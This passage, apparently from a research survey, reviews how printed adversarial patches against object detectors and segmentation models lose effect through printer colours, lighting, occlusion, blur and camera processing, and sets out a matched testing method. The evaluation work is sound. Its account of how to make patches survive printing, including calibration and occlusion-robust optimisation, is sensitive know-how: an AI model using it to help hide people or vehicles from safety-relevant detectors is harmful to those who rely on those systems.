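| SegFormer-B0 | 10.5 | 14.6 | Yes |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | 4.0 | 5.0 | No |
| UPerNet-Swin-T | 3.4 | 3.2 | No |
| SegFormer-B2 | 1.2 | 1.7 | Yes |
| *Labels pixels, class from a text prompt* | | | |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | 22.7 | 10.8 | Yes |
| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | 16.6 | 4.4 | Yes |
| *Detects objects* | | | |
| YOLOv8n | 2.5 | 0.7 | Yes |
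| Faster R-CNN | 2.3 | 1.6 | By 0.04 points |
| RetinaNet | 2.0 | 1.7 | No |
| FCOS | 1.7 | 0.7 | Yes |

Restricting the patch to printable colours clearly improved its results on three of the six fixed-class models but worsened them on CLIPSeg and two detectors. On CLIPSeg, the restriction halved net success with one prompt and cut it by about three-quarters with the other. Neither the restricted nor the unrestricted patch had much effect on any detector.

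With only three runs on each side, the two ranges would separate completely in one comparison out of ten even if the colours made no difference, so about one separation among the twelve rows could be luck. The changes on DeepLabv3 and CLIPSeg are at least eight times the typical variation between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain them, but the change on SegFormer-B0 is only 2.3 times that variation. The DeepLabv3 figure also covers few images, because the model found the vehicle in only 27% of the views even without a patch.

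The study's results show why repeating the optimisation is useful. In the original single run, the patch with measured colours did better on all six models with fixed classes, but after two more runs the advantage was clear on only three.

The gains do not seem to come from printable colours being duller and fewer, which might keep the optimiser from relying on fine, vivid detail that disappears at a distance. In tests with eleven further patches on SegFormer-B0, eight-colour palettes with a mean chroma of 32.8, 47.7 and 58.6 gave practically the same attack success rates, at 15.1%, 14.6% and 14.2%. Only a very dull eight-colour palette, with a mean chroma of 16.4, was clearly worse, at 10.3%. Varying the number of colours from 3 to 32 produced no trend.

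The choice of hues mattered most. Three palettes with random hues, but about as much chroma as the measured palette and the same number of colours, scored 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%. This spread is three times the variation between repeated runs with the same palette. Shrestha and colleagues leave open why the printer's particular hues suited some models. Each palette had only one run, on one model, so small differences between them mean little.

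The whole comparison was simulated, with software pasting the patches into rendered scenes, although the list of colours came from a real print. The team's small test with printed decals did not settle whether the effect carried over. The patch with evenly spaced colours was tested with those colours unchanged, even though half of them were at least 8.0 CIEDE2000 units from any colour the printer could make. The results therefore show that designing a patch within a printer's gamut need not weaken it, but not what happens when someone prints a patch designed without regard to the gamut.

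### From pasted patch to printed sticker

Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, tested software-designed patches for five objects and two detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. They first pasted each patch into a photograph of its object. They then printed the patch as a sticker on an industrial printer costing about $35,000, attached it to the object and photographed the object again from half a metre away.

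Averaged over both detectors, confidence in the object was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with the pasted patch and 0.90 with the sticker. **Retention**, the printed effect divided by the pasted effect, was

$$\frac{0.97 - 0.90}{0.97 - 0.66} = \frac{0.07}{0.31} \approx 23\%$$

The printed effect is so small that rounding matters: the ten individual scores give about 20%. The average also hides large differences between objects, as the scores for YOLOv3 show:

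| Object | No patch | Pasted patch | Printed sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Bottle | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Cup | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Potted plant | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Mean | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

Retention was 53% for the cup and 6% for the stop sign. The potted plant was easier to detect with the sticker than without it. The cup accounts for the entire average drop, because the small changes for the other four objects cancel out.

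Retention also depends on how it is measured. At a confidence threshold of 0.50, the pasted patches worked in two of the ten combinations of object and detector, hiding the cup and the plant from YOLOv3. The stickers worked in none, so retention measured by attack success would be zero.

These losses come from the camera as well as the printer, because the stickers were photographed and the pasted patches were not. Biton and colleagues name two causes, inaccurate printed colours and noise in the photographs, but their test does not separate them. They also did not test plain stickers for comparison, so part of the printed patches' small effect may come from covering the object.

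The team compared three patch files with photographs of the stickers from three cameras to show how much printing alters a patch. On average, 99.34% of the pixels differed. This figure counts every pixel whose value changed at all, so it would be 100% if every pixel became brighter by one level out of 255, a difference nobody could see.

The percentage means little, as the study's own control shows. The team photographed an unchanged scene every 30 seconds under constant laboratory conditions. On average, 78.26% of the pixels differed from one photograph to the next, even though nothing had been printed in between and the scene looked the same.

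Biton and colleagues also report the largest change at any pixel, which averaged 221 levels between file and sticker and 75 between repeated photographs. This suggests that the stickers had larger errors, but it describes only the worst pixel, and a slight misalignment at the border between a black and a white area could produce a difference that large. A median colour difference per pixel, like the one Shrestha and colleagues calculated for their chart, would be a much better measure of the size of the change.

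The team concludes that an attacker has to optimise the patch in the physical world. Their framework, PAPLA, does this without a printer. It projects a patch onto the object, photographs the result, adjusts the patch and repeats. But the poor results of ten stickers do not show that physical optimisation is necessary, because an attacker can also measure the colour errors and allow for them in software.

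### Colour calibration for newer models

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, used software to simulate how printing and photography change a patch's colours. Their patches targeted models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They printed a board of reference colours and photographed it under real conditions. They then trained a small neural network on the pairs of file and photographed colours to predict how any colour in the file would appear when printed and photographed. During optimisation, the program passed the patch through this network before pasting it into the picture.

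The correction from a photographed board covers the printer, camera and room lighting together, whereas the scanned chart of Shrestha and colleagues mainly captures the printer and its material. A scanned chart is more useful for a patch that will appear in many places. A photographed board matches one place more closely, but the experimenter has to photograph it again if the lighting or camera changes.

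Huang and colleagues show a photograph of the real printed patch beside two simulated versions. The uncalibrated version has visibly different colours, and the calibrated one is much closer to the photograph. They say that the uncorrected difference substantially weakens the physical attack, but they compare the patches only visually and don't report success rates with and without calibration. The comparison is good evidence that colour errors remain a practical problem with recent models, but it does not show how much these errors weaken an attack.

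The network also converts each colour without regard to its neighbours, so it can learn that a bright green will look dull but cannot represent blur, ink spreading into the next texel, or a reflection that covers only part of the sheet.

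## What light, surfaces and cameras do to a printed patch

A printed patch reflects some of the light that reaches it, and the camera turns that light into pixel values. These values change with the lighting even when the patch file does not, so the same sheet can look pale at noon and dark at dusk.

### From ink to pixel value

A simplified formula for the value $v$ that the camera records, calculated separately for red, green and blue, is

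$$v = \Gamma\left(\operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\left[\,k\,\big(h * (rL + G)\big) + n\,\right]\right)$$

$L$ is the light falling on the patch, and $r$ is the **reflectance**, the share of that light that the ink or paper reflects. $G$ is gloss, light that reflects off the surface as it would off a mirror, without taking on the ink's colour. The blur $h$, from the lens or from movement, mixes each point with its neighbours. The exposure $k$ sets how much signal the sensor produces from a given amount of light, and $n$ is noise. **Clipping** sets every value above 1 to 1, because a sensor can record only a limited amount of light. $\Gamma$ is the curve that image files use to encode brightness, which gives dark tones more of the available values. Most cameras then compress the picture.

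Suppose white paper reflects 80% of the light, and that light and exposure in a shaded scene together multiply this figure by 0.125. The paper produces a signal of 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.10. The standard encoding curve turns this into a pixel value of 0.35, while a white square pasted from the file keeps its value of 1.0.

| Condition (invented numbers) | White | Grey | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted from the file | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
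| Printed, in shade | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Printed, in shade, with gloss adding 0.05 to the signal | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Printed, overexposed (multiplied by 2.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |

Shade reduces the difference between white and black from 1.00 to 0.29, and gloss reduces it further, to 0.16, mostly by lightening the black. Overexposure makes the white and grey areas identical, and darkening the photograph afterwards cannot separate them.

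*MotionPatch* (2026), a method for designing adversarial clothing in simulated street scenes, uses part of this formula. Its software multiplies reflectance by light, adds light from nearby sources, clips the result and encodes it. When the team optimised the pattern under uniform light instead, its success rate in simulation fell from 84.95% to 71.24%.

A cruder correction is to darken the whole patch by a fixed amount. *We Can Always Catch You* (2021) reports that printed patches were usually darker than their digital files, by 30 levels out of 255 on average. The team subtracted 30 from every value during optimisation and blurred the patch slightly. In the paper's example, a patch that had failed in print worked after these changes. Unlike shade, subtraction does not reduce contrast, because it lowers white and black by the same amount.

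### One scene under controlled light

In *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), Shack, Petrovic and Saukh changed the conditions around printed patches one at a time and tried to reproduce each change digitally. Their indoor scene contained a bottle, a cup, a potted plant in a vase, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person, lit by a lamp of adjustable colour and brightness. They took most photographs with a 720p webcam and repeated the brightness and colour tests with a 1080p camera.

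The team printed two patches on ordinary paper. The "global" patch, made with Lee and Kolter's method, can lie anywhere in the scene and is meant to suppress all of YOLOv3's detections. The team scored it by mean average precision (mAP), where lower means a stronger attack. The "local" patch has to overlap one object and hide it from YOLOv5, so the team scored it by the detector's confidence in that object.

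Changing the angle or size of the global patch had similar effects in print and on screen. The patch still worked when tilted up to about 40 degrees away from the camera, but it stopped working when the team rotated it by more than 20 degrees within the picture plane, even though its optimisation had included random rotations. Enlarging it from 10% to 30% of the picture's width made it more effective. The pasted version had the stronger effect in both tests. The team had matched the patch sizes, so the difference probably came from colour, sharpness or light. A photograph of the print showed duller colours and softer edges than the file.

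Size also mattered for the local patch. YOLOv5's confidence in the person was 0.68 with a patch 4 cm wide, 0.17 at 7 cm and zero at 11 cm. The racket needed a larger patch. Confidence in it was 0.86 at 7 cm and 0.09 at 11 cm. The team used patches of random noise to check that the drops were not simply due to covering too much of the object.

For the brightness test, the team fixed the camera's exposure and varied the light in the room from 4 to 61 lux. When the picture became bright enough to clip, the printed global patch stopped working and mAP returned to its no-patch level. The pasted patch kept working over the whole range. Dimming the light made little difference to either patch, which agrees with the finding in *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* that patches still work after large reductions in brightness.

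The digital test may have missed the failure because the team matched the two settings by the overall brightness of the pictures. Two pictures can have the same average brightness even when one has lost far more of the patch to clipping. The team also fixed the camera's exposure to avoid the trade-off between brightness and noise that comes with an automatic setting. This made overexposure possible, which they call a common problem in applications such as autonomous driving. A camera on automatic would have reduced its exposure as the room became brighter, so the test shows the effect of overexposure, which a bright room need not cause.

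The local patch mostly behaved the other way round. The table shows YOLOv5's confidence in four objects, each with a printed patch on it:

| Light in the room | Person | Plant | Bottle | Tennis racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal light, no patch | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 4 lux | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.37 | – |
| 10 lux | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 15 lux | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 25 lux | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
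| 45 lux | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 61 lux | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.71 |

More light helped the patch hide the person and the bottle, but on the racket the patch worked best in dim light. Shack and colleagues suggest that the local patch clipped less because it had fewer bright spots, but this does not explain the racket result. Light also affects how easily the detector finds an object without a patch, so separating the two effects would require testing each object unpatched at every light level. The results contradict any general rule that printed patches fail in bright light.

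### Coloured light and the 64 per cent figure

In the study's best-known result, from a test with coloured light, YOLOv3 had an mAP of 0.40 with the printed patch in the scene and 0.14 in the closest digital imitation of the same picture. Shack and colleagues describe this as a discrepancy of about 64% in patch performance, which is the difference of 0.26 divided by 0.40, allowing for rounding.

The imitation contained a pasted patch. According to an appendix, every digital test of the global patch used the original file, and the method section describes pasting the patch into a picture and then transforming the result. But a caption in the workshop version (which lists the first author as Schack) puts the colour change before the patch, so there is some doubt about the order. If the team recoloured the scene first, the coloured light did not affect the patch.

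In either case, the 64% combines what the patch lost in printing and photography with any error in imitating the light. To measure the lighting error alone, the team would have had to photograph the printed patch under ordinary light, recolour that photograph and compare it with one taken under the coloured lamp.

Calculating how much effect the patch lost when printed requires the mAP without a patch, so the 64% figure does not measure that loss. If that mAP were 0.80 in both pictures, an invented value, the printed patch would have lowered it by 0.40 and the pasted one by 0.66. The printed patch's effect would then be 39% smaller than the pasted patch's.

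The imitation was also imprecise. The team trained a small neural network to calculate the changes in brightness, contrast, hue and saturation that would make a photograph taken in natural light resemble one taken under the lamp. They had only 28 images, with 23 for training and one for the final test. The mean squared error was 0.53. If that was measured on standardised pixel values, as the description of the training suggests, the network failed to account for about half the variation between pixels.

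Adjustments of this kind cannot fully reproduce coloured light, because a surface reflects a fixed fraction of each colour in the light that reaches it. Under a blue lamp, red ink has almost no red light to reflect, so it looks nearly as dark as black ink and part of the printed pattern disappears. A digital hue change turns the red into another colour that is still easy to tell from black. The software also applies the same four adjustments to every pixel, whereas a lamp lights some parts of a scene more strongly than others.

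When the lamp was varied through its full range of colours, the printed global patch failed at hues between about 200 and 300 degrees on the colour wheel, roughly blue to magenta. Changing only the hue digitally caused slight disturbances between 150 and 200 degrees. The local patch was weakest under reddish light, below 30 degrees and above 300. On the bottle, for example, it reduced confidence to zero at 132 degrees but only to 0.53 at 305. Shack and colleagues suggest that the detectors' training photographs contained few red or violet scenes. The lamp also changed the scene's brightness, so hue may not account for all the difference.

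### Sunlight and gloss

*GRAPHITE* (2020) reports a much larger effect of light on printed stickers designed to make a model classify a stop sign as "turn left ahead". The attack succeeded in 80% of 100 simulated views. The team then photographed the printed version from 14 positions, five times each. The attack succeeded in 55.7% of the indoor photographs, whether the lights were on or off, and in none of the outdoor ones.

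When the team digitally darkened the outdoor photographs, the success rate rose to 52.9%. This suggests the camera had recorded most of the pattern but at the wrong brightness, since darkening cannot restore clipped colours. The darkening also affected the sign around the stickers, so the experiment does not show that the stickers' colours alone were responsible. In a separate test from a moving car, lowering the brightness and raising the contrast increased success from 19% to 47.6% of 42 frames.

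The team blames sun glare and a blue area that printed poorly. Their optimisation had simulated changes in light by **gamma correction**, which raises each pixel value to a power. This leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so pure blue (0, 0, 1) never faded in simulation, and the optimiser relied on it. Real blue ink also reflects some red and green light, so it can look pale in strong sun.

Two other stickers in the same paper were tested from a moving car. One caused the stop sign to be misclassified as a speed limit sign in 97.5% of frames, and another as a pedestrian sign in 82.1%. Testing one patch outdoors therefore reveals little about how sunlight affects patches with other colours.

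No published experiment seems to compare glossy and matte prints of the same patch. The outdoor failure in *GRAPHITE* is the closest evidence, but it combines strong light, possible reflections and the poorly printed blue. It would be easy to print one file on both finishes and photograph the prints from the same positions.

### Covering part of the patch

An arm or a bag often hides part of a patch worn on the body. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DePatch*, measured this with printed posters on the fronts of three people's shirts. They compared their own patch with the person-hiding patch by Thys and colleagues, two patterns designed for clothing (AdvTshirt and AdvTexture), and T-SEA, which was not designed for printing. An attack succeeded if YOLOv2 had a confidence below 0.5 or drew a box with an IoU below 0.5. The table gives success rates in per cent:

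| Patch | Uncovered, at 3 m | 10% covered | 30% covered | One hand in front | Both hands in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | 59.3 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| AdvTshirt | 66.7 | 36.1 | 16.9 | 68.8 | 8.3 |
| AdvTexture | 81.5 | 55.6 | 25.0 | 70.4 | 29.2 |
| T-SEA | 46.3 | 34.3 | 16.7 | 75.0 | 29.2 |
| DePatch | 89.8 | 88.9 | 75.0 | 95.8 | 81.3 |

The patch by Thys and colleagues seems to have almost stopped working when a tenth of it was covered, but distance could be part of the reason. Cheng and colleagues do not say how far away the people with covered posters stood. Without any covering, the patch did best at 3 metres. It succeeded in 12% of frames at 1.5 metres and in none at 4.5 metres.

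The study also doesn't control for the effect of covering the poster. A hand in front of a poster also hides part of the person, which may be why three of the patches did better with one hand in front of them than with none. A plain poster covered in the same way would have shown how many of the failures the hands caused.

The team's digital test did include a random-noise patch as a control. With no masking, the patch by Thys and colleagues lowered average precision by 63 percentage points more than the noise did. Masking a random 10% of both patches reduced the difference to 45 points, and masking 30% reduced it to 21, so the pasted patch kept 71% and 33% of its effect, respectively. The printed patch lost much more, although the two tests used different measures and the printed test had other complications.

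Cheng and colleagues attribute the fragility to optimisation, which adjusts all parts of a patch together, so each part can come to depend on the others. To prevent this, they erased random blocks of the patch at each optimisation step, so the remaining blocks had to work without them. In the digital test, their patch kept 97% of its effect with 10% of it masked and 65% with 30% masked.

A defence called *Jujutsu* (2021) provides some further evidence that printing makes patches more fragile. It masks part of a suspected patch and fills in the gap. Masking a small share was enough to stop a printed patch filmed next to a mobile phone, but not pasted patches. The team attributes the difference to the camera. However, the printed patch also occupied more pixels than the pasted ones, and it was filmed with only one object.

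### Folds

Apart from the crumpled patches that Wu and colleagues tried, there seems to be no published measurement of how folds alone affect a printed patch. In *DAP*, Guesmi and colleagues (2024) added artificial creases during optimisation, then photographed people holding the printed patch. The detector found the person in only 35% of the 100 photographs. The photographs also varied in angle, distance and light, so this result does not isolate the effect of folding.

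The study reports success rates of 82.28% for pasted patches on YOLOv7 and 65% for printed patches on YOLOv3-tiny, a smaller detector, so the difference between the rates doesn't measure the loss from printing alone.

Measuring the effect of folds would require photographing a print flat, folding it and recording the folds, then photographing it again in the same place. A fold hides a strip of the pattern and tilts parts of the sheet towards or away from the light, so two areas of the same ink can have different pixel values. Software that only bends the pattern leaves out this shading.

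### Motion blur

Movement blurs a patch by the distance it travels while the camera is collecting light. If someone wearing a patch walks across the camera's view at 1.5 metres per second and the exposure lasts 1/50 of a second, the patch moves 3 cm. If each texel is 1 mm wide, the blur covers 30 texels, enough to erase fine detail. With an exposure of 1/500 of a second, it covers only three. The same patch may therefore fail indoors, where cameras need longer exposures, and work in daylight.

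Published tests do not isolate how much blur weakens an ordinary printed patch. *TPatch* (2024) comes closest, with a patch designed to stay inactive until the attacker causes a particular kind of blur in the camera. The team photographed real blur from a car travelling at 40 to 60 km/h in low light and estimated its strength. When they added blur of that strength to 500 images, it never activated the patch by accident. Five times as much blur, equivalent to 200 to 300 km/h, activated it in 5.2% of images. These figures measure accidental activation in simulation, not the effect of blur on a patch meant to be active all the time.

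Shack and colleagues tested blur digitally by smoothing pictures that contained a patch. The patch had no effect on detection under strong smoothing and began to work only when enough fine detail remained. Distance similarly reduces detail, including when a drone climbs.

Some printed patches survive movement. In *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (2022), researchers put a printed patch on the bonnets of two remote-controlled toy cars and filmed them driving towards the camera. The patch made the detector give the car the wrong label in 95.9% of cases, compared with 3.7% for random pixels of the same size and shape. But an object moving straight towards a camera shifts less in the picture than one crossing it, and the toy cars may have moved too slowly to blur much.

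It also matters whether the patch or its target is moving. Lee and Kolter's printed patch hid moving objects from a webcam as long as the patch stayed still. The patch then stays sharp while motion blurs the target, which may help the attack.

### Differences between cameras

After light reaches the sensor, the camera's processing fills in missing colour values, reduces noise, and adjusts colour and contrast. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (2024), Wei, Wang and colleagues photographed the same scenes with two ordinary cameras and four phones, 20 times per camera for each patch. A patch of random noise never succeeded. The printed patch by Thys and colleagues succeeded in 35% of the photographs from the Canon, 20% from each of the Sony, Huawei and Samsung, 10% from the Redmi and none from the iPhone.

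These rates mean between zero and seven successes per camera. Even if all six cameras were equally easy to fool, differences this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The comparison is still a good reason to use more than one camera, since someone with only the iPhone would have concluded that the patch did not work.

Wei, Wang and colleagues describe camera processing as a natural defence that weakens attacks, but in their digital tests it sometimes strengthened them. Without simulated processing, the pasted patch by Thys and colleagues had a net attack success of 12.4 percentage points over random noise. Under four simulated camera settings, the figure rose to between 14.4 and 23.4.

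Printed patches worked better when they were optimised for a range of settings. A patch made with simulated camera processing succeeded in 90% to 100% of photographs, depending on the camera, compared with 55% to 85% for one made without it.

Compression comes last and can remove more of the pattern. When Cheng and colleagues applied JPEG compression to pictures with their pasted patch, average precision rose from 17.75% to 27.16%, so the attack became weaker but still worked. Noise changes with every photograph, as it did in Biton and colleagues' repeated pictures of an unchanged scene. A borderline patch may therefore work in one photograph and fail in another, so taking several from the same position gives a better estimate of how often it works.

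## How to run a matched comparison of pasted and printed patches

A comparison is matched if the pasted and printed tests differ only in how the patch got into the picture. Many published comparisons aren't matched, often because researchers paste patches into existing photographs but photograph the printed patches somewhere else. Differences in the results can then come from the scenes as well as from the patching method.

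A matched comparison has four steps:

1. Fix the patch file, its printed size, the model, the threshold and the definition of success.
2. Photograph each scene three times: empty, with a printed control and with the printed patch.
3. Paste the patch and the control into the empty photograph, at the position, angle and apparent size of the prints.
4. Score all five pictures in the same way, counting only scenes in which the model recognises the object in the empty photograph.

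### Deciding before the first photograph

Both tests have to start from the same file, because any change to the file changes the attack. To repeat three earlier attacks that used adversarial clothing, *Area is all you need* (2023) used screenshots of the patches, taken by zooming in on figures in the published PDFs. The team printed one of them at 38 by 20 cm, apparently smaller than the original. If a copy like this does worse than the published patch, the reason could be the screenshot, the size or the printing.

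Choosing a threshold after seeing the results can make the loss from printing look larger or smaller. Suppose an object scores 0.20 with the pasted patch and 0.45 with the printed one. At a threshold of 0.50 both patches hide the object, but at 0.30 only the pasted patch does. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem for most of their detectors by setting the threshold on a standard collection of ordinary photographs, at the value that best balanced missed objects against false detections.

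Experimenters also need a rule for excluding photographs. Shrestha and colleagues excluded three pairs because the camera was closer than the distances they had simulated, and they reported that one of these pairs contained the session's only success. Reporting this lets readers who disagree with the rule include that pair in their own analysis.

### Photographing each scene three times

The empty photograph shows whether the model recognises the object at all. Experimenters need one for every distance, angle and kind of light. *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* (2019) bases its proposed score on this point. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, the detector's confidence fell as the camera moved away, even when the target carried no patch or only random noise. An experimenter whose only empty photograph was a close-up would blame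 the patch for failures caused by distance.

The camera should stay on a tripod while someone adds and removes the prints. Shrestha and colleagues photographed their model vehicles with and without the decal from the same position, seconds apart, so each pair shared the same light and viewpoint. Wu and colleagues took 600 photographs with posters but only 30 without, or one for every 20. Those 30 are enough for an average baseline but not for a scene-by-scene match, especially as a person cannot hold exactly the same pose.

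With automatic exposure, a large white sheet can make the camera darken the whole picture, including the object. Experimenters can fix the exposure to remove this effect, or leave it automatic to include what a real camera would do. Either choice is reasonable if they report it.

Taking several photographs of each arrangement helps, since Biton and colleagues found that most pixels changed between photographs of an unchanged scene. A second empty photograph at the end of the series is also useful. If the model recognises the object in the first empty photograph but not in the last, the light or the camera has changed, or the scene is so borderline that noise can change the result.

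### Choosing the control

The size-matched control measures how often a detector misses an object just because something covers it. In pasted tests by Wu and colleagues, a Faster R-CNN detector's average precision for people was 82.2% without a patch, 50.0% with a plain grey one and 23.5% with a patch optimised against the detector. The grey patch alone produced more than half of the drop. On the four detectors that Shrestha and colleagues tested in simulation, an ordinary cargo marking had a success rate between a third and nine-tenths of the patch's. One detector, FCOS, missed 5.3% of vehicles with the patch and 4.9% with the marking.

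These results also depend on the choice of control. In the test by Wu and colleagues, random noise lowered average precision only to 59.8%, a drop about ten points smaller than the one plain grey caused. The choice mattered more, relative to the patch's own effect, for SegFormer-B0, a pixel-labelling model that Shrestha and colleagues tested. It failed on 12.7% of vehicles with the patch, 8.2% with a grey square and 0.1% with the cargo marking. Net attack success is therefore 12.6 percentage points against the marking but only 4.5 against the square.

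The right control depends on the claim. A grey sheet tests whether the patch does more than cover the object. Wu and colleagues also held one of their patches upside down, which kept its colours and detail. It did poorly, which suggests that the detectors were responding to something more specific than a busy, colourful texture. Brown and colleagues compared a patch meant to produce the label "toaster" with a picture of a real toaster. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* that an adversarial patch should work better than print-outs of other objects or textures, because an attacker could use those without any optimisation.

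The control should be printed on the same paper as the patch and attached in the same way, so that both cast the same shadow and catch the same glare. Testers cannot use a digital control to measure how often a real sheet of paper hides the object.

### Pasting the patch where the print was

The photograph with the printed patch shows where the pasted one should go. Software can locate the print's four corners and calculate the perspective transformation that maps the corners of the patch file onto them. Since the camera has not moved, the same transformation puts the file in the right place in the photograph without the patch. The four corners are enough for a flat patch, but the software needs more reference points if the surface is curved or creased.

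Skipping this step gives the pasted patch a different viewpoint from the printed one. *REAP* criticises earlier digital tests for assuming square patches aligned with the image edges and for ignoring changes in pose. Small errors in size also matter, because a pasted patch 10% too narrow and 10% too short has 19% less area than it should.

Other ways of recovering the view can introduce their own errors. Shrestha and colleagues planned to calculate the camera's position from a printed frame of markers, but someone had reassembled the frame incorrectly, so they calculated the distance from the known length of the model vehicle. Yuan and Zhang matched the view but pasted the patch into a computer reconstruction of the scene instead of a photograph, so part of the difference they measured may come from the reconstruction.

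Sometimes it is impossible to take a matching photograph without the patch. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* explains that outdoors, the camera, vehicle and light all change slightly between flights. The experimenter can instead paste the digital patch directly over the printed one in the photograph. The position, angle and size then match automatically, but the experimenter still needs nearby frames without the patch to check that the model can recognise the vehicle.

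The main pasted version should keep the file's original colours and brightness, because the aim is to measure how much the results of an ordinary pasted test differ from those of the printed one. A second pasted version, adjusted to the light in the scene, can show how much of that difference a simple correction removes.

### Scoring 100 invented scenes

Suppose an experimenter photographs 100 scenes with a car in each, and the model finds the car in 90 of the empty photographs. The other ten scenes drop out, because a patch cannot hide a car that the model never found. The results for the remaining 90 are:

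| Picture | Cars missed | Share of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty photograph | 0 | 0% |
| Pasted control | 9 | 10% |
| Printed control | 18 | 20% |
| Pasted patch | 72 | 80% |
| Printed patch | 36 | 40% |

The printed control causes more failures than the pasted one, perhaps because of its shadow and glare. The detector misses half as many cars with a plain sheet of paper as with the printed patch.

If the experimenter kept all 100 scenes and the model missed the other ten cars in every version, the success rates would be 82% and 46%. Both would be too high, and the difference between them would shrink from 40 to 36 points.

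The empty photographs are worth checking before you print a large batch of patches. When Shrestha and colleagues tried to test a model that marks vehicle pixels, only 5 of their 24 empty photographs met their standard for recognition, so they could not report a success rate. They recommend checking the photographs before the session.

### Three ways to express the loss

Let $A_d$ and $A_p$ be the attack success rates of the pasted and printed patch, and $C_d$ and $C_p$ the failure rates with the pasted and printed control. The **digital-to-physical gap** in success rates is

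$$A_d - A_p = 80\% - 40\% = 40 \text{ points}$$

The gap in success rate between pasted and printed patches is easy to understand, but it makes weak patches look good. A patch that succeeds in 10% of scenes when pasted cannot lose more than 10 percentage points, even if printing removes its effect entirely. The gap can also hide losses in very strong patches. If a pasted patch lowers every car's detection score far below the threshold, printing can remove much of that effect without the detector finding any more cars, so the gap stays at zero.

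Retention corrects for the size of the pasted effect:

$$\frac{A_p}{A_d} = \frac{40\%}{80\%} = 50\%$$

Retention becomes unreliable when the pasted patch rarely works. If a patch succeeds twice when pasted and once when printed, retention is also 50%, but one more printed success would raise it to 100%. Retention also counts failures that any sheet of paper would cause. By the same formula, the plain control in this example has a retention of 200%.

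The difference in net attack success takes the controls into account:

$$(A_d - C_d) - (A_p - C_p) = (80\% - 10\%) - (40\% - 20\%) = 50 \text{ points}$$

The pattern's net success fell by more than the raw gap, because covering the car accounted for a larger share of the printed successes. It dropped from 70 points to 20, a net retention of 29%. If the two controls had failed equally often, subtracting them would have changed the retention but not the gap.

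Net success can understate a patch's effect when the control causes many failures. Suppose the control hides the car in 54 of 90 scenes and the patch hides it in those 54 and another 27. Net success is 30 percentage points, yet the patch hid the car in 27 of the 36 scenes where the model still found it with the control, or 75%. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* notes this problem and therefore proposes a conditional success rate, which counts only the pictures in which the model still finds the target despite a grey patch.

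The conditional rate works well for pasted patches because a model normally gives the same output for the same file. Photographs vary, so the model would miss some cars in a second photograph of the printed control that it detected in the first. The conditional rate for a plain sheet is therefore above zero, even though the sheet has no adversarial pattern. Photographing the control twice and treating the second set as if it showed a patch measures this error. The pasted and printed rates should also use the same scenes, those in which the model detects the car with both controls.

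Errors can cancel out in any of these measures, as they did in Yuan and Zhang's averages. A comparison should therefore give results separately for each range of distance and angle, with the number of scenes in each.

### How many scenes are enough

Matching lets testers count the scenes in which the two tests disagree. In the invented example, suppose the pasted patch alone succeeded in 40 scenes, the printed patch alone in 4, and both in 32. The 40-percentage-point gap then has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28 to 52 points. With only 18 eligible scenes and the same proportions, the interval would be about 14 to 66 points.

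These calculations assume that the scenes are independent. Ninety photographs of one car, taken from slightly different places, give little information about other cars. Shrestha and colleagues therefore calculated their intervals by repeatedly resampling whole vehicles instead of photographs. They had only three test vehicles, so one resample in nine contained the same vehicle three times, and the intervals were very wide. More photographs of the same three vehicles would not have narrowed the intervals much.

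Smaller effects take larger samples to detect. Shrestha and colleagues' printed trial was so small that it could only put an upper bound on the success rate. They estimate that distinguishing a rate of 12.1% from zero would take on the order of 100 matched pairs.

### Finding where the loss happens

The gap alone does not show whether the printer, the camera or the scene weakened the patch. Two tests between the pasted and printed ones can narrow this down. The experimenter first prints the whole pasted picture and photographs it, then lays a printed patch on a printed copy of the empty photograph. Continuing the invented example:

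| Test | Successes out of 90 | Lost since the previous test | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted patch | 72 | – | – |
| Re-photographed composite | 63 | 9 | Printer and camera |
| Printed patch on a printed picture | 54 | 9 | A separate sheet, with a real edge and hand placement |
| Printed patch on the real object | 36 | 18 | Real surface, depth and light |

Half of the loss appears only when the patch is on a real car, which would suggest that the scene is the largest problem and that better colour correction might achieve little. If most of the loss had appeared in the composite, as Wu and colleagues inferred from their paper dolls, the printer and camera would deserve attention first.

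Each test needs its own empty (patch-free) version and its own control. Printing and photographing a picture also degrades the image of the car, which has now been photographed twice. The model may miss the car in the reprint even without a patch, and a car that is already hard to recognise is easier to hide. The table assumes that the model found all 90 cars in the reprinted empty pictures.

A small print can also leave the printer with too few dots for each texel, as with miniatures. If a picture is printed 30 cm wide and the patch takes up a tenth of its width, the patch is only 3 cm across. Printing the picture larger reduces the problem.

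### Why the shares depend on the order

The table seems to divide the loss into three parts, but a different order of tests could give different parts. Consider just two causes, dull printed colours and blur from the camera, with these invented success rates:

| | Sharp | Blurred |
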